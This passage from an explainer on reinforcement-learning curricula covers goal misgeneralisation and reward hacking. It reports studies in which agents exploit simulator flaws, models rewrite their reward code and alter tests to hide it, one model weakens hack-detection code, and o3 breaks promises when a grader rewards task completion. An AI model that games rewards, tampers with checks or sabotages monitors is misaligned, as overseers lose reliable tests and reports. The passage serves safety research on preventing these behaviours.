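10. What share of the practice tasks could the agent learn from at the start? If the share was large, a big effect of order would be surprising and needs stronger evidence.

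## When easy training tasks teach the wrong goal

A curriculum can raise every training score and still teach the agent the wrong goal. In the ten-step corridor, the goal was at the end in every stage, so "walk to the goal" and "walk to the end" required the same steps. An agent that had learned to walk to the end would pass every stage, but it might walk past the goal if someone moved it to the middle.

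This is *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a *proxy goal*, which required nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal during training. "Goal" here describes only the agent's behaviour, whatever the network represents internally. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. In the boat race, by contrast, the reward was faulty, and the agent got a high score by circling a lagoon. An agent with a proxy goal scores badly even on its training reward once the two goals require different actions.

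### Coins, walls and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places after training, the agent still crossed the level competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further.

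The CoinRun agent's policy and value network learned different proxies. The value network gave its highest ratings near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The policy had apparently learned to move right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 attempts that got that far, whereas a policy that had learned to seek the wall would have stopped there.

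In a second game, the agent collects keys in a maze and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Opening a chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory.

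An agent can also fail in a new situation because it lacks the skill. To distinguish this from pursuing the wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that an agent's path through a small grid came from heading for some square rather than from a policy with no goal. The probability was 0.9999 for an agent that walked to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that got stuck after starting from an unfamiliar square. The calculation is practical only in very small environments, so in the games the researchers relied on watching what the agents did.

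### Why simplified tasks invite proxy goals

Designers often make a task easier by holding something fixed, such as keeping the goal in one place, including only one object to find, or making keys always worth collecting. This can remove the situations in which the intended goal and a proxy require different actions. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer a proxy when it is easier to recognise than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback, as collecting keys does compared with opening chests.

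A little variety in the training tasks may not be enough to keep an agent from learning the wrong goal. In one maze, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Teachers that choose tasks by pass rate could make the problem worse. Suppose an agent always runs past a coin in the middle of a level. Its pass rate is zero, so the level's learnability is also zero and the teacher avoids it. A learning-progress teacher would not favor the level either. But the agent's regret on it is at its maximum.

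### How an agent with the wrong goal can pass

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn this observation into two theorems. They classify levels by comparing a proxy goal with the intended one:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese.
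- A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best intended return by more than a chosen amount C. If the cheese is elsewhere, an agent can run to the corner and stay there.

A maze in which the agent cannot reach the cheese is non-distinguishing. Every policy earns zero reward there, so training on it does not teach the agent to prefer the cheese to the corner.

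The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after training. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly on every level. After training, that policy's return falls short of the best possible by more than β × C.

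For example, suppose that finding the cheese earns 1 and everything else earns 0, that 1 percent of training levels have the cheese away from the corner, and that training stops within 2 percent of the best return. An agent that ignores the cheese and runs to the corner averages

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

The threshold is 0.98, so the agent passes. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90 percent of the levels after training, this agent averages 0.1, while an agent that seeks the cheese still averages 1.

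Training to within 0.5 percent of the best return would rule this agent out, because its return of 0.99 is below 0.995. Raising the share of distinguishing levels to 3 percent would also rule it out, but an agent could then still run to the corner on two thirds of those levels and lose only 0.02. Testing on levels from the training distribution may not reveal the problem, because if 1 percent of levels are distinguishing, a random set of 100 test levels contains none about 37 percent of the time.

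This theorem shows only that an agent with the wrong goal may pass training. The agent that seeks the cheese also passes, and the network and the learning method determine which of the two agents training produces.

### What minimising the worst regret rules out

The second theorem replaces average return with the minimax-regret game described earlier, in which a teacher picks the levels with the highest regret and the agent tries to make that regret small. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this objective does not permit the wrong goal, however rare distinguishing levels are in the original distribution:

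1. The agent can see the whole level, so one policy can do its best on every level. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on its worst level, and so on every other level.
3. Whatever mixture of levels the agent meets later, its average return falls short of the best by at most ε.

In the example, the agent that runs to the corner has a regret of 1 on any level with reachable cheese elsewhere, far above the permitted 0.02. If the teacher's levels only come within δ of the highest regret, the shortfall is at most ε + δ. The researchers also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best return on every possible mixture of levels must meet this standard.

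The guarantee is strong because it applies only to policies that nearly minimise worst-case regret. Such a policy must play almost perfectly on every level, which requires the right skills as well as the right goal. The theorem does not show that a training method will find such a policy.

It also weakens when the agent cannot see everything it needs. In the earlier T-shaped maze example, an agent could meet the standard without learning to solve any ordinary maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to such cases by permitting a larger shortfall, and suggest Beukman and colleagues' round-by-round method as a remedy.

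### Testing the theorems in three mazes

The researchers then tried existing methods on three kinds of maze. The last column gives roughly the share of distinguishing levels at which random sampling stopped producing the wrong goal:

| Maze | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese placed at random | 10% |
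| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

(The classification is approximate. A few randomly placed pieces of cheese are unreachable, for instance, and some layouts with many keys don't penalise collecting them all.)

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 percent, with 0 and 100 percent for comparison, and tested the agents on 256 distinguishing levels. Agents that failed these tests went to the corner or the dish, or hoarded keys, but still did well on non-distinguishing levels. They were therefore still capable but pursued the wrong goal. In the dish maze, the researchers had encouraged agents to pursue the dish by giving the network six copies of its position and only one of the cheese's.

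The experiments compared random sampling with ACCEL and a version of Prioritized Level Replay that trains only on replayed levels. ACCEL and Prioritized Level Replay each ran with two estimates of regret. The practical estimate subtracted the agent's current average return from the highest return seen on that level during training. The exact one used a program that computed the best possible return for each maze.

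In most cases, the regret-based teachers chose distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling did. With the cheese in the corner, all of them kept the agent from learning the wrong goal when only 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some did at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. The weaker combinations failed once distinguishing levels became too rare, because a teacher cannot replay a level it has never encountered.

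The failures were often partial. When the researchers kept the walls the same and moved the cheese through 122 positions, some agents found it in part of the maze and missed it elsewhere. With better methods or a larger share of distinguishing levels, agents found the cheese in more positions.

The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than random sampling. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely earns a high return there by chance. Suppose the best possible return is close to 3 but the agent has never earned more than 1 and now averages 1. The estimated regret is then 0 and the true regret is almost 2, so the teacher treats the level as mastered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think this error affected ACCEL more than Prioritized Level Replay because ACCEL has more freedom to change levels.

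Each method had the same number of policy-update steps, but the regret-based methods took about twice as long to run because they also had to test levels. The extra time alone probably doesn't explain their advantage, because in the dish maze, random sampling became only slightly more reliable with substantially longer training.

### If distinguishing levels are missing or wrongly rewarded

The method does not require knowledge of the proxy goal in advance, but it needs a way to build levels that distinguish that goal from the intended one. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits changed walls and starting positions but did not move the cheese away from the corner. When edits could also move the cheese, ACCEL could prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal even if the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

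Choosing among levels cannot help if none of them separates the two goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training may then produce a capable agent with the wrong goal. The proof assumes that both goals have the same best policies in every training environment and sharply different ones in some other environment. Langosco and colleagues, for example, trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, and it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. A designer who lacks a level that separates the goals could have the agent ask a person for help in unfamiliar situations.

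The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing levels, which may be unusual cases that the designer thought about least. Suppose a programming error rewards the agent for reaching the corner whenever the cheese is somewhere else. An agent that seeks the cheese then has high regret on those levels, and a regret-based teacher will keep choosing them until the agent learns to run to the corner. The teacher would amplify the error, while random sampling would rarely expose the agent to it.

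### When the goal changes during training

An agent can pursue a proxy for part of its training and the intended goal later. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, tracked this in a simplified version of the corner maze, an open grid of 11 by 11 squares. In their main setting, the cheese was in the corner in 40 percent of attempts and at a random position in the rest. Training typically went through three stages:

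1. The agent moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It went to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if that was on a shortest path.
3. It went directly to the cheese.

Each stage lasted a long time and ended abruptly. In one run, stopping training at checkpoint 2,000 would have produced an agent that ran to the corner, even though most of its training levels had the cheese at a random position. A flat training curve is therefore weak evidence that the agent has settled on its final goal.

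The stages depended on how often the cheese was placed at random and on the discount factor. An agent trained with the cheese always in the corner never learned to seek it elsewhere, and one trained only on random positions had no reason to favour the corner. Agents skipped the second stage when the discount factor was 0.99 and 60 or 70 percent of attempts used random positions.

Elliott and colleagues explain the stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. Their measure of complexity reflects, roughly, how precisely the network's weights must be set for a policy to work. It averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. For an idealised learner, they show that a complex policy with lower regret overtakes a simple one after about n attempts, where

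n / ln n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

Suppose the policy that seeks the cheese is 200 units more complex than the proxy policy and has 0.3 less regret. The switch to it then comes after about 5,800 attempts. If distinguishing levels were ten times rarer, the difference in regret would shrink to 0.03 and the switch would come after about 75,000 attempts. A curriculum that leaves out most distinguishing levels could make the proxy last much longer. The formula applies to an idealised form of Bayesian learning, and its exact relation to ordinary training is unknown, so the numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

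A follow-up by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, found that a few starting positions affected whether the switch happened. In these, either the cheese was one square to the right of the corner and the agent started on the left edge, or the cheese was one square below the corner and the agent started on the top edge. An agent that ran to the corner ended up beside the cheese, so a single unusual step would earn the reward. That may be why these positions helped, since they work like the nearest starts in a reverse curriculum. When the researchers removed them from training, 67 of 100 runs reached the third stage, compared with 96 of 105 normally and 89 of 100 when they removed other positions.

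The same work found traces of the earlier goal inside the network. Soon after the switch, the agent reached the cheese from every direction, but its network still seemed to use a simpler method for the cases that the corner-seeking policy had already solved. This difference faded with further training, while the agent's behaviour hardly changed.

### Predicting the goal from the training sequence

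Designers would prefer to know which goal a curriculum will teach before they run it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 298 agents. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and most then trained on a second object. Brown and Young tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

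The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in about 90 percent of the pairs held back for testing. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect.

Early training left lasting preferences. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two objects shared a feature, early training also hindered later learning. An agent trained first on red diamonds valued red more after training on red crosses, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

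Brown and Young model this by giving each colour and shape a value and adding the two to get the value of an object. Each stage of training raises the values of the goal's features until their total reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, every value starts at 0, the fixed level is 1 and both features learn equally fast:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
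| Red diamonds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

After training on red diamonds, a red cross is already worth 0.5, so the second stage of training adds only another 0.5, split between red and cross. The model then predicts that the agent will choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, even though its most recent training rewarded crosses. The full model also allows the agent to learn about features at different speeds and allows features to affect one another.

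The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 88 percent of clear-cut cases. A version that counted only the last stage scored 77 percent. Excluding attempts in which the agent reached neither object lowered these scores to 79 and 72 percent. The scores include data used to fit the model, but its errors were almost as small on training sequences not used for fitting. A version that ignored the order of the stages scored 87 percent, so most of the predictive power came from knowing which goals the agent had trained on.

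In this model, a later stage without the old goal does little to remove the agent's preference for it. Including the old goal in later mazes as an unrewarded distractor, as distinguishing levels do, lowers the goal's value whenever the agent might choose it. The evidence comes from one type of network in small mazes, with at most two stages and one run per sequence. The model also requires a list of the relevant features, which was easy to write for coloured shapes but would be much harder for a task with proxies that nobody has noticed.

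## When practice rewards exploits and score-seeking

The boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon earned its reward through a flaw in the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. A curriculum can make reward hacking more common by giving the agent more practice on tasks that allow it.

### Tools and exploits in hide-and-seek

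Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. The agents got no reward for using objects, but competition led the hiders to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then to lock the ramps away before the seekers could move.

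After several hundred million games, the seekers found a flaw in the simulator. Agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and this worked even when they were standing on a box. A seeker could therefore climb onto a box, hold on to it and ride it across the arena to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box in advance. Some hiders also used a flaw in the simulator's collision handling to remove ramps from the arena.

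Competition rewarded any winning strategy, so it reinforced box-riding just as it reinforced shelter-building. The exploit also changed the rest of the curriculum, because the hiders then had to practise defending against a move that would be impossible outside the simulator.

### How a filter can favour flawed tasks

A teacher that selects tasks by pass rate can favour flawed ones even without any competition. Suppose a language model attempts a coding task ten times. It never solves the task honestly, but in three attempts it passes by exploiting a weakness in the tests. The pass rate is 0.3, which gives a learnability of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25. The teacher keeps the task, but only because the tests are flawed. If someone repaired them, the pass rate would fall to 0 and the teacher would drop the task.

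In GRPO, a group of eight attempts at this task contains both passes and failures 94 percent of the time. Every pass is an exploit, so the updates make exploiting more likely and everything else less likely. Other scores have the same weakness. Learning progress rises as the model gets better at the exploit, and estimating regret as the best return so far minus the average return gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

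Filtering can also increase the proportion of flawed tasks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks have flaws like this one, and the model always solves or always fails 700 of the other 950. A filter that removes those 700 leaves 300 tasks, including the 50 flawed ones, so the flawed share rises from 5 to about 17 percent.

These invented numbers show that the formulas allow this effect, but not how often it happens. To measure it, a researcher could check a set of tasks for flaws before and after filtering, then train one model on the filtered tasks and another on a random selection of the same size.

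Some checkers have exploitable weaknesses. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to work out a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether a submitted rule gave the right label for each example. Models trained on checkable rewards stopped looking for the rule and listed the labels one by one. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to graders compressing many qualities of an answer into one number, so that a valid argument and a fabricated one can get the same score.

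### Do exploits spread to other tasks?

An exploit that works on one faulty test does limited damage. The problem is more serious if practising exploits on some tasks makes a model look for them elsewhere, or behave badly in other ways.

In an early test, described in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a purpose-built curriculum of increasingly gameable tasks. At first the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and later by altering a checklist that recorded its progress. After training, the researchers gave it access for the first time to the code that calculated its reward. It changed the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts (about 0.14 percent), and in 7 of these it also altered the tests in a way that hid the change. A model trained only to be helpful never changed the code in 100,000 attempts. The difference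 is too large to put down to chance, although the rate was low and the tasks were artificial and easy to exploit.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training that were known to be vulnerable to reward hacking. The researchers first told the model about possible exploits, either through extra training documents or in its instructions. As the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it deliberately weakened the code in 12 percent of attempts. When the researchers prevented the hacking, the wider misbehaviour did not develop.

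Later studies found that reward hacking led to less misbehaviour of other kinds. The UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with two families of open models, Olmo 3 and gpt-oss, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models reliably learned to hack, but other misbehaviour appeared only in some settings and varied considerably between runs. It was more common when training did not penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. In that setting, the model reasoned openly about the exploit.

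Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks without describing the exploits in advance. The models then hacked more often on some unfamiliar tasks, mainly those that resembled their training, but tests for sabotage and similar misbehaviour showed essentially no change. The models often tried one exploit and stopped when it failed. They seem to have learned a collection of tricks more than a general drive to get reward, although longer training or more varied tasks might have produced a different result.

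The starting model also affects how often an agent uses exploits without being asked. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, trained models to imitate examples of 13 kinds, and tested them on the other 13. When the instructions asked them to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and gpt-oss-20b each found about 35 percent. Without that request, gpt-oss-20b still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. In EleutherAI's earlier attempts with reinforcement learning instead of imitation, smaller Qwen models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the instructions asked for it.

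*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested four games with different loopholes and found that exploits carried over to other games in "structured but limited ways". In several cases, exploits were harder to remove when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning than when it had copied them from another model. Ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, and in those cases task scores would not have revealed the problem.

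### A shortcut with a clean control

These studies are hard to compare because their tasks, models and exploits all differ. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) isolated the effect of one regularity in the practice tasks. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained two versions of each model with GRPO. For one version the correct answer was always option A, while for the other the same options were shuffled. Every reward was correct, so this is a language-model counterpart to the cheese that always lay in the corner, not an exploit of a faulty grader.

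On a test with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67 percent after practice with shuffled options and 26 percent after practice in which A was always correct. After the second kind of practice, it chose A 99 percent of the time. It also chose A in 72 to 80 percent of cases on 50 questions about other subjects, compared with 24 to 32 percent for the versions trained on shuffled options. On a question that offered a harmful choice and an honest one, it picked the harmful choice 84 percent of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. The model had therefore learned to prefer option A's position rather than harmful answers.

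Qwen2.5-3B still worked out the right answer but then selected a wrong option in 66 percent of cases, according to a second language model that checked its reasoning. The exact rate is uncertain because a simpler check, which looked only at the last number in the reasoning, gave 19 percent. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, but the accuracy of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 82 to 31 percent, so size alone did not predict which models would pick up the shortcut.

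### Why varied practice may favour reward-seeking

The position habit works only while an answer's position predicts reward, and shuffling the answers breaks that link. A more general habit is *reward-seeking*, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader (the program or model that scores its answers) will reward, rather than on the task or the user's request. Reward hacking can occur without reward-seeking, since a model may repeat one exploit by rote without any idea of a grader. A reward-seeker, in turn, will behave well wherever good behaviour earns the highest score.

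That makes reward-seeking difficult to remove by choosing better tasks. An agent that runs to the corner loses reward when the cheese is elsewhere, but adding tasks that the grader scores correctly does not penalise a reward-seeker.

More varied tasks could even help it spread. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post with a toy model from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a race between two ways of earning reward. In a share q of its attempts, the language model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that, with an average reward of S. In the rest it relies on skills specific to the task, with an average reward of L. The expected reward is

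q × S + (1 − q) × L

If S is greater than L, training increases q. But practice also increases L, and if L reaches S while q is still small, reward-seeking loses its advantage before it becomes common.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Let q be 0.01, S 0.6 and L 0.4. Each quantity follows an S-shaped curve controlled by an underlying setting, which training adjusts. If all the settings learn equally fast, one task pushes them upwards in these proportions:

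- for reward-seeking, q(1 − q)(S − L) = 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002
- for the task's own skill, (1 − q)L(1 − L) = 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.24

The task skill gets about 120 times the push that reward-seeking gets, so it will probably close the gap first. But suppose there are 100 tasks, and reward-seeking transfers fully between them while task skills don't transfer at all. Each task skill still gets a push of 0.24, from its own task, but reward-seeking gets 0.002 from every task, or about 0.2 in total. Reward-seeking can then spread before the task skills close the gap.

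The toy model therefore has a threshold of task variety above which reward-seeking dominates, and the threshold is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start. In simulations with up to 10,000 tasks, each tenfold drop in the starting share of reward-seeking multiplied the number of tasks needed by roughly the same factor.

The result depends on reward-seeking having an advantage on average and transferring between tasks at least as well as other skills. Flawed tasks would increase the advantage, and so would vague tasks whose grading criteria the agent can guess. It is less certain that reward-seeking transfers as well as other skills, since honest habits such as checking one's work are also useful in many tasks. If those habits transfer just as easily, task variety gives reward-seeking less of an edge. In the model, every attempt is also either reward-seeking or not, the effects of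 different tasks add up, and the two kinds of skill develop separately. Relaxing the last assumption could help reward-seeking, because an agent that wants reward can use its task skills to get it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies how different training pressures make a trait more or less common. This lets researchers test explanations they had previously argued about in words. The paper tests the framework on several training set-ups and models.

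Variety helps remove narrow proxies such as "run to the corner" or "choose A", but if the toy model's prediction holds for large models, variety may also strengthen a proxy that works everywhere.

### Measuring what a model thinks the grader wants

A model's reasoning sometimes mentions the grader, but the model can also act on beliefs it never writes down. Asking it to choose between the grader's wishes and the user's is also unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer it expects to score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs and checked whether its behaviour changed with them, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

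They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers a certain coding style and a user or developer who prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure is

gap = (use of the style when the grader prefers it) − (use of the style when the grader prefers the opposite)

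If the first copy uses the style in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the user would have a negative gap. Reversing both preferences matters because documents about a style might make a model use it more often, regardless of who prefers it.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests and three matters of style, the grader's gap rose during the run, though the size of the rise varied by test. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed comparatively flat. The rise therefore did not simply come from later versions getting better at following any preference they read about.

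They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and could finish the task only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of attempts in which it did so:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

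Without any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the first column. The documents about an honest grader made the big difference, so the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it expected to earn reward. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than usual, perhaps because they drew its attention to honesty.

A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes two checks of the method. The researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to favour the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership, and the measure correctly identified the favoured party each time on short Python tasks. They also tested the two hacking models from Redwood Research. For one coding style, the grader's gap was 33 points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained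 to hack. Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned hacking less thoroughly.

The gpt-oss result complicates the evidence on whether reward hacking spreads to wider misbehaviour. The hacking version was much more sensitive to a grader's preferences, yet it showed almost no wider misbehaviour in Redwood's tests. A model can evidently become more reward-seeking without becoming deceptive or destructive when no reward is apparent.

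The o3 experiment followed a single run and did not compare varied training with narrow training, so it does not test the toy model's explanation for the rise. The same trend might not appear in other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on checkable rewards, and did not replicate the effect. Olmo's training differs from o3's in too many ways to identify the reason, and this was a project for a training course, not a large study. But the result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning on checkable answers always produces reward-seekers.

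### Repairing the tasks

The most direct remedy is to fix flawed graders or remove the tasks they grade before training. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, preventing hacking also prevented the wider misbehaviour. Teachers that select tasks by pass rate can help locate the flaws. If a model suddenly starts passing a task it had always failed, someone should read the successful attempts before the teacher assigns that task more often.

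Repairing tasks after a model has learned to exploit them is less reliable. Mishra and colleagues trained the models that preferred option A for another 200 steps with shuffled answers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the share of cases where correct reasoning led to a wrong choice fell from 66 to about 1 percent. But in two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs, the model still chose A for about 84 percent of the questions on other subjects. Denison and colleagues found that training a model not to game the early tasks reduced its tampering with the reward code but did not eliminate it.

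When designers cannot find every flaw in advance, they can have a monitor detect exploits during training and penalise them, but the model may then learn exploits the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative to penalties called GRAFT. When the monitor flags an attempt, GRAFT confines the resulting update to a separate set of parameters, which the researchers remove after training. In their experiments, removing these parameters could prevent hacking, including kinds the monitor had missed, and the model still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors.

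### Changing what the exploit means

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried keeping the flawed tasks but changing the instructions to present the exploit as acceptable during training, a method called *inoculation prompting*. Hacking then no longer means disobeying instructions, so the model is less likely to generalise from cheating to other bad behaviour. A one-line change like this reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, even though the model still hacked in more than 99 percent of attempts.

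The method therefore limits how far the damage spreads, but the model still exploits nearly every task instead of learning to solve it. After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

The reasoning behind inoculation suggests that forbidding exploits while rewarding them should increase wider misbehaviour. Redwood tested this by adding a strict prohibition partway through training. Hacking dropped briefly and then recovered, but the models still showed almost no wider misbehaviour. How a model interprets its instructions may therefore depend on the model and on how it first learned about exploits.

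### Practice in beneficial traits

A designer can also add tasks that reward behaviour the other tasks may erode. For *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, often under pressure. They mixed a small amount of these conversations into OpenAI's usual reinforcement-learning data. A comparison model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of compute.

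The model trained with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, which covered subjects such as reward hacking, deception and health advice. The benchmarks overlap in what they measure, so this is weaker evidence than 44 independent successes, but the improvements extended well beyond the practice material. Training on beneficial behaviour in health conversations alone improved results on reward hacking and deception. Results on health also improved when the training conversations left out health and science.

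The model was also harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile instructions, but it responded to helpful ones as well as the comparison model did. In another test, the researchers trained models to give bad medical advice. Misbehaviour spread to other subjects much less in the model with beneficial-trait training. However, the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so some of this resistance may have come from reinforcement learning in general.

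These benchmarks cannot fully distinguish a model that has become more honest from one that has learned that graders reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues' late version of o3 also looked honest when its documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. A useful test would be to give their contrasting documents to a model trained on beneficial traits. If those traits do not depend on the grader, the model's behaviour should change little.

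In an open replication, *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) found mixed support. They trained gpt-oss-20b for 100 steps on their own practice conversations and ordinary tasks with checkable answers, and reproduced the main results, including better scores on alignment benchmarks and greater resistance to hostile instructions. The effects were much weaker on two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect their conversations were not good enough to improve these models, which also had less room for improvement.
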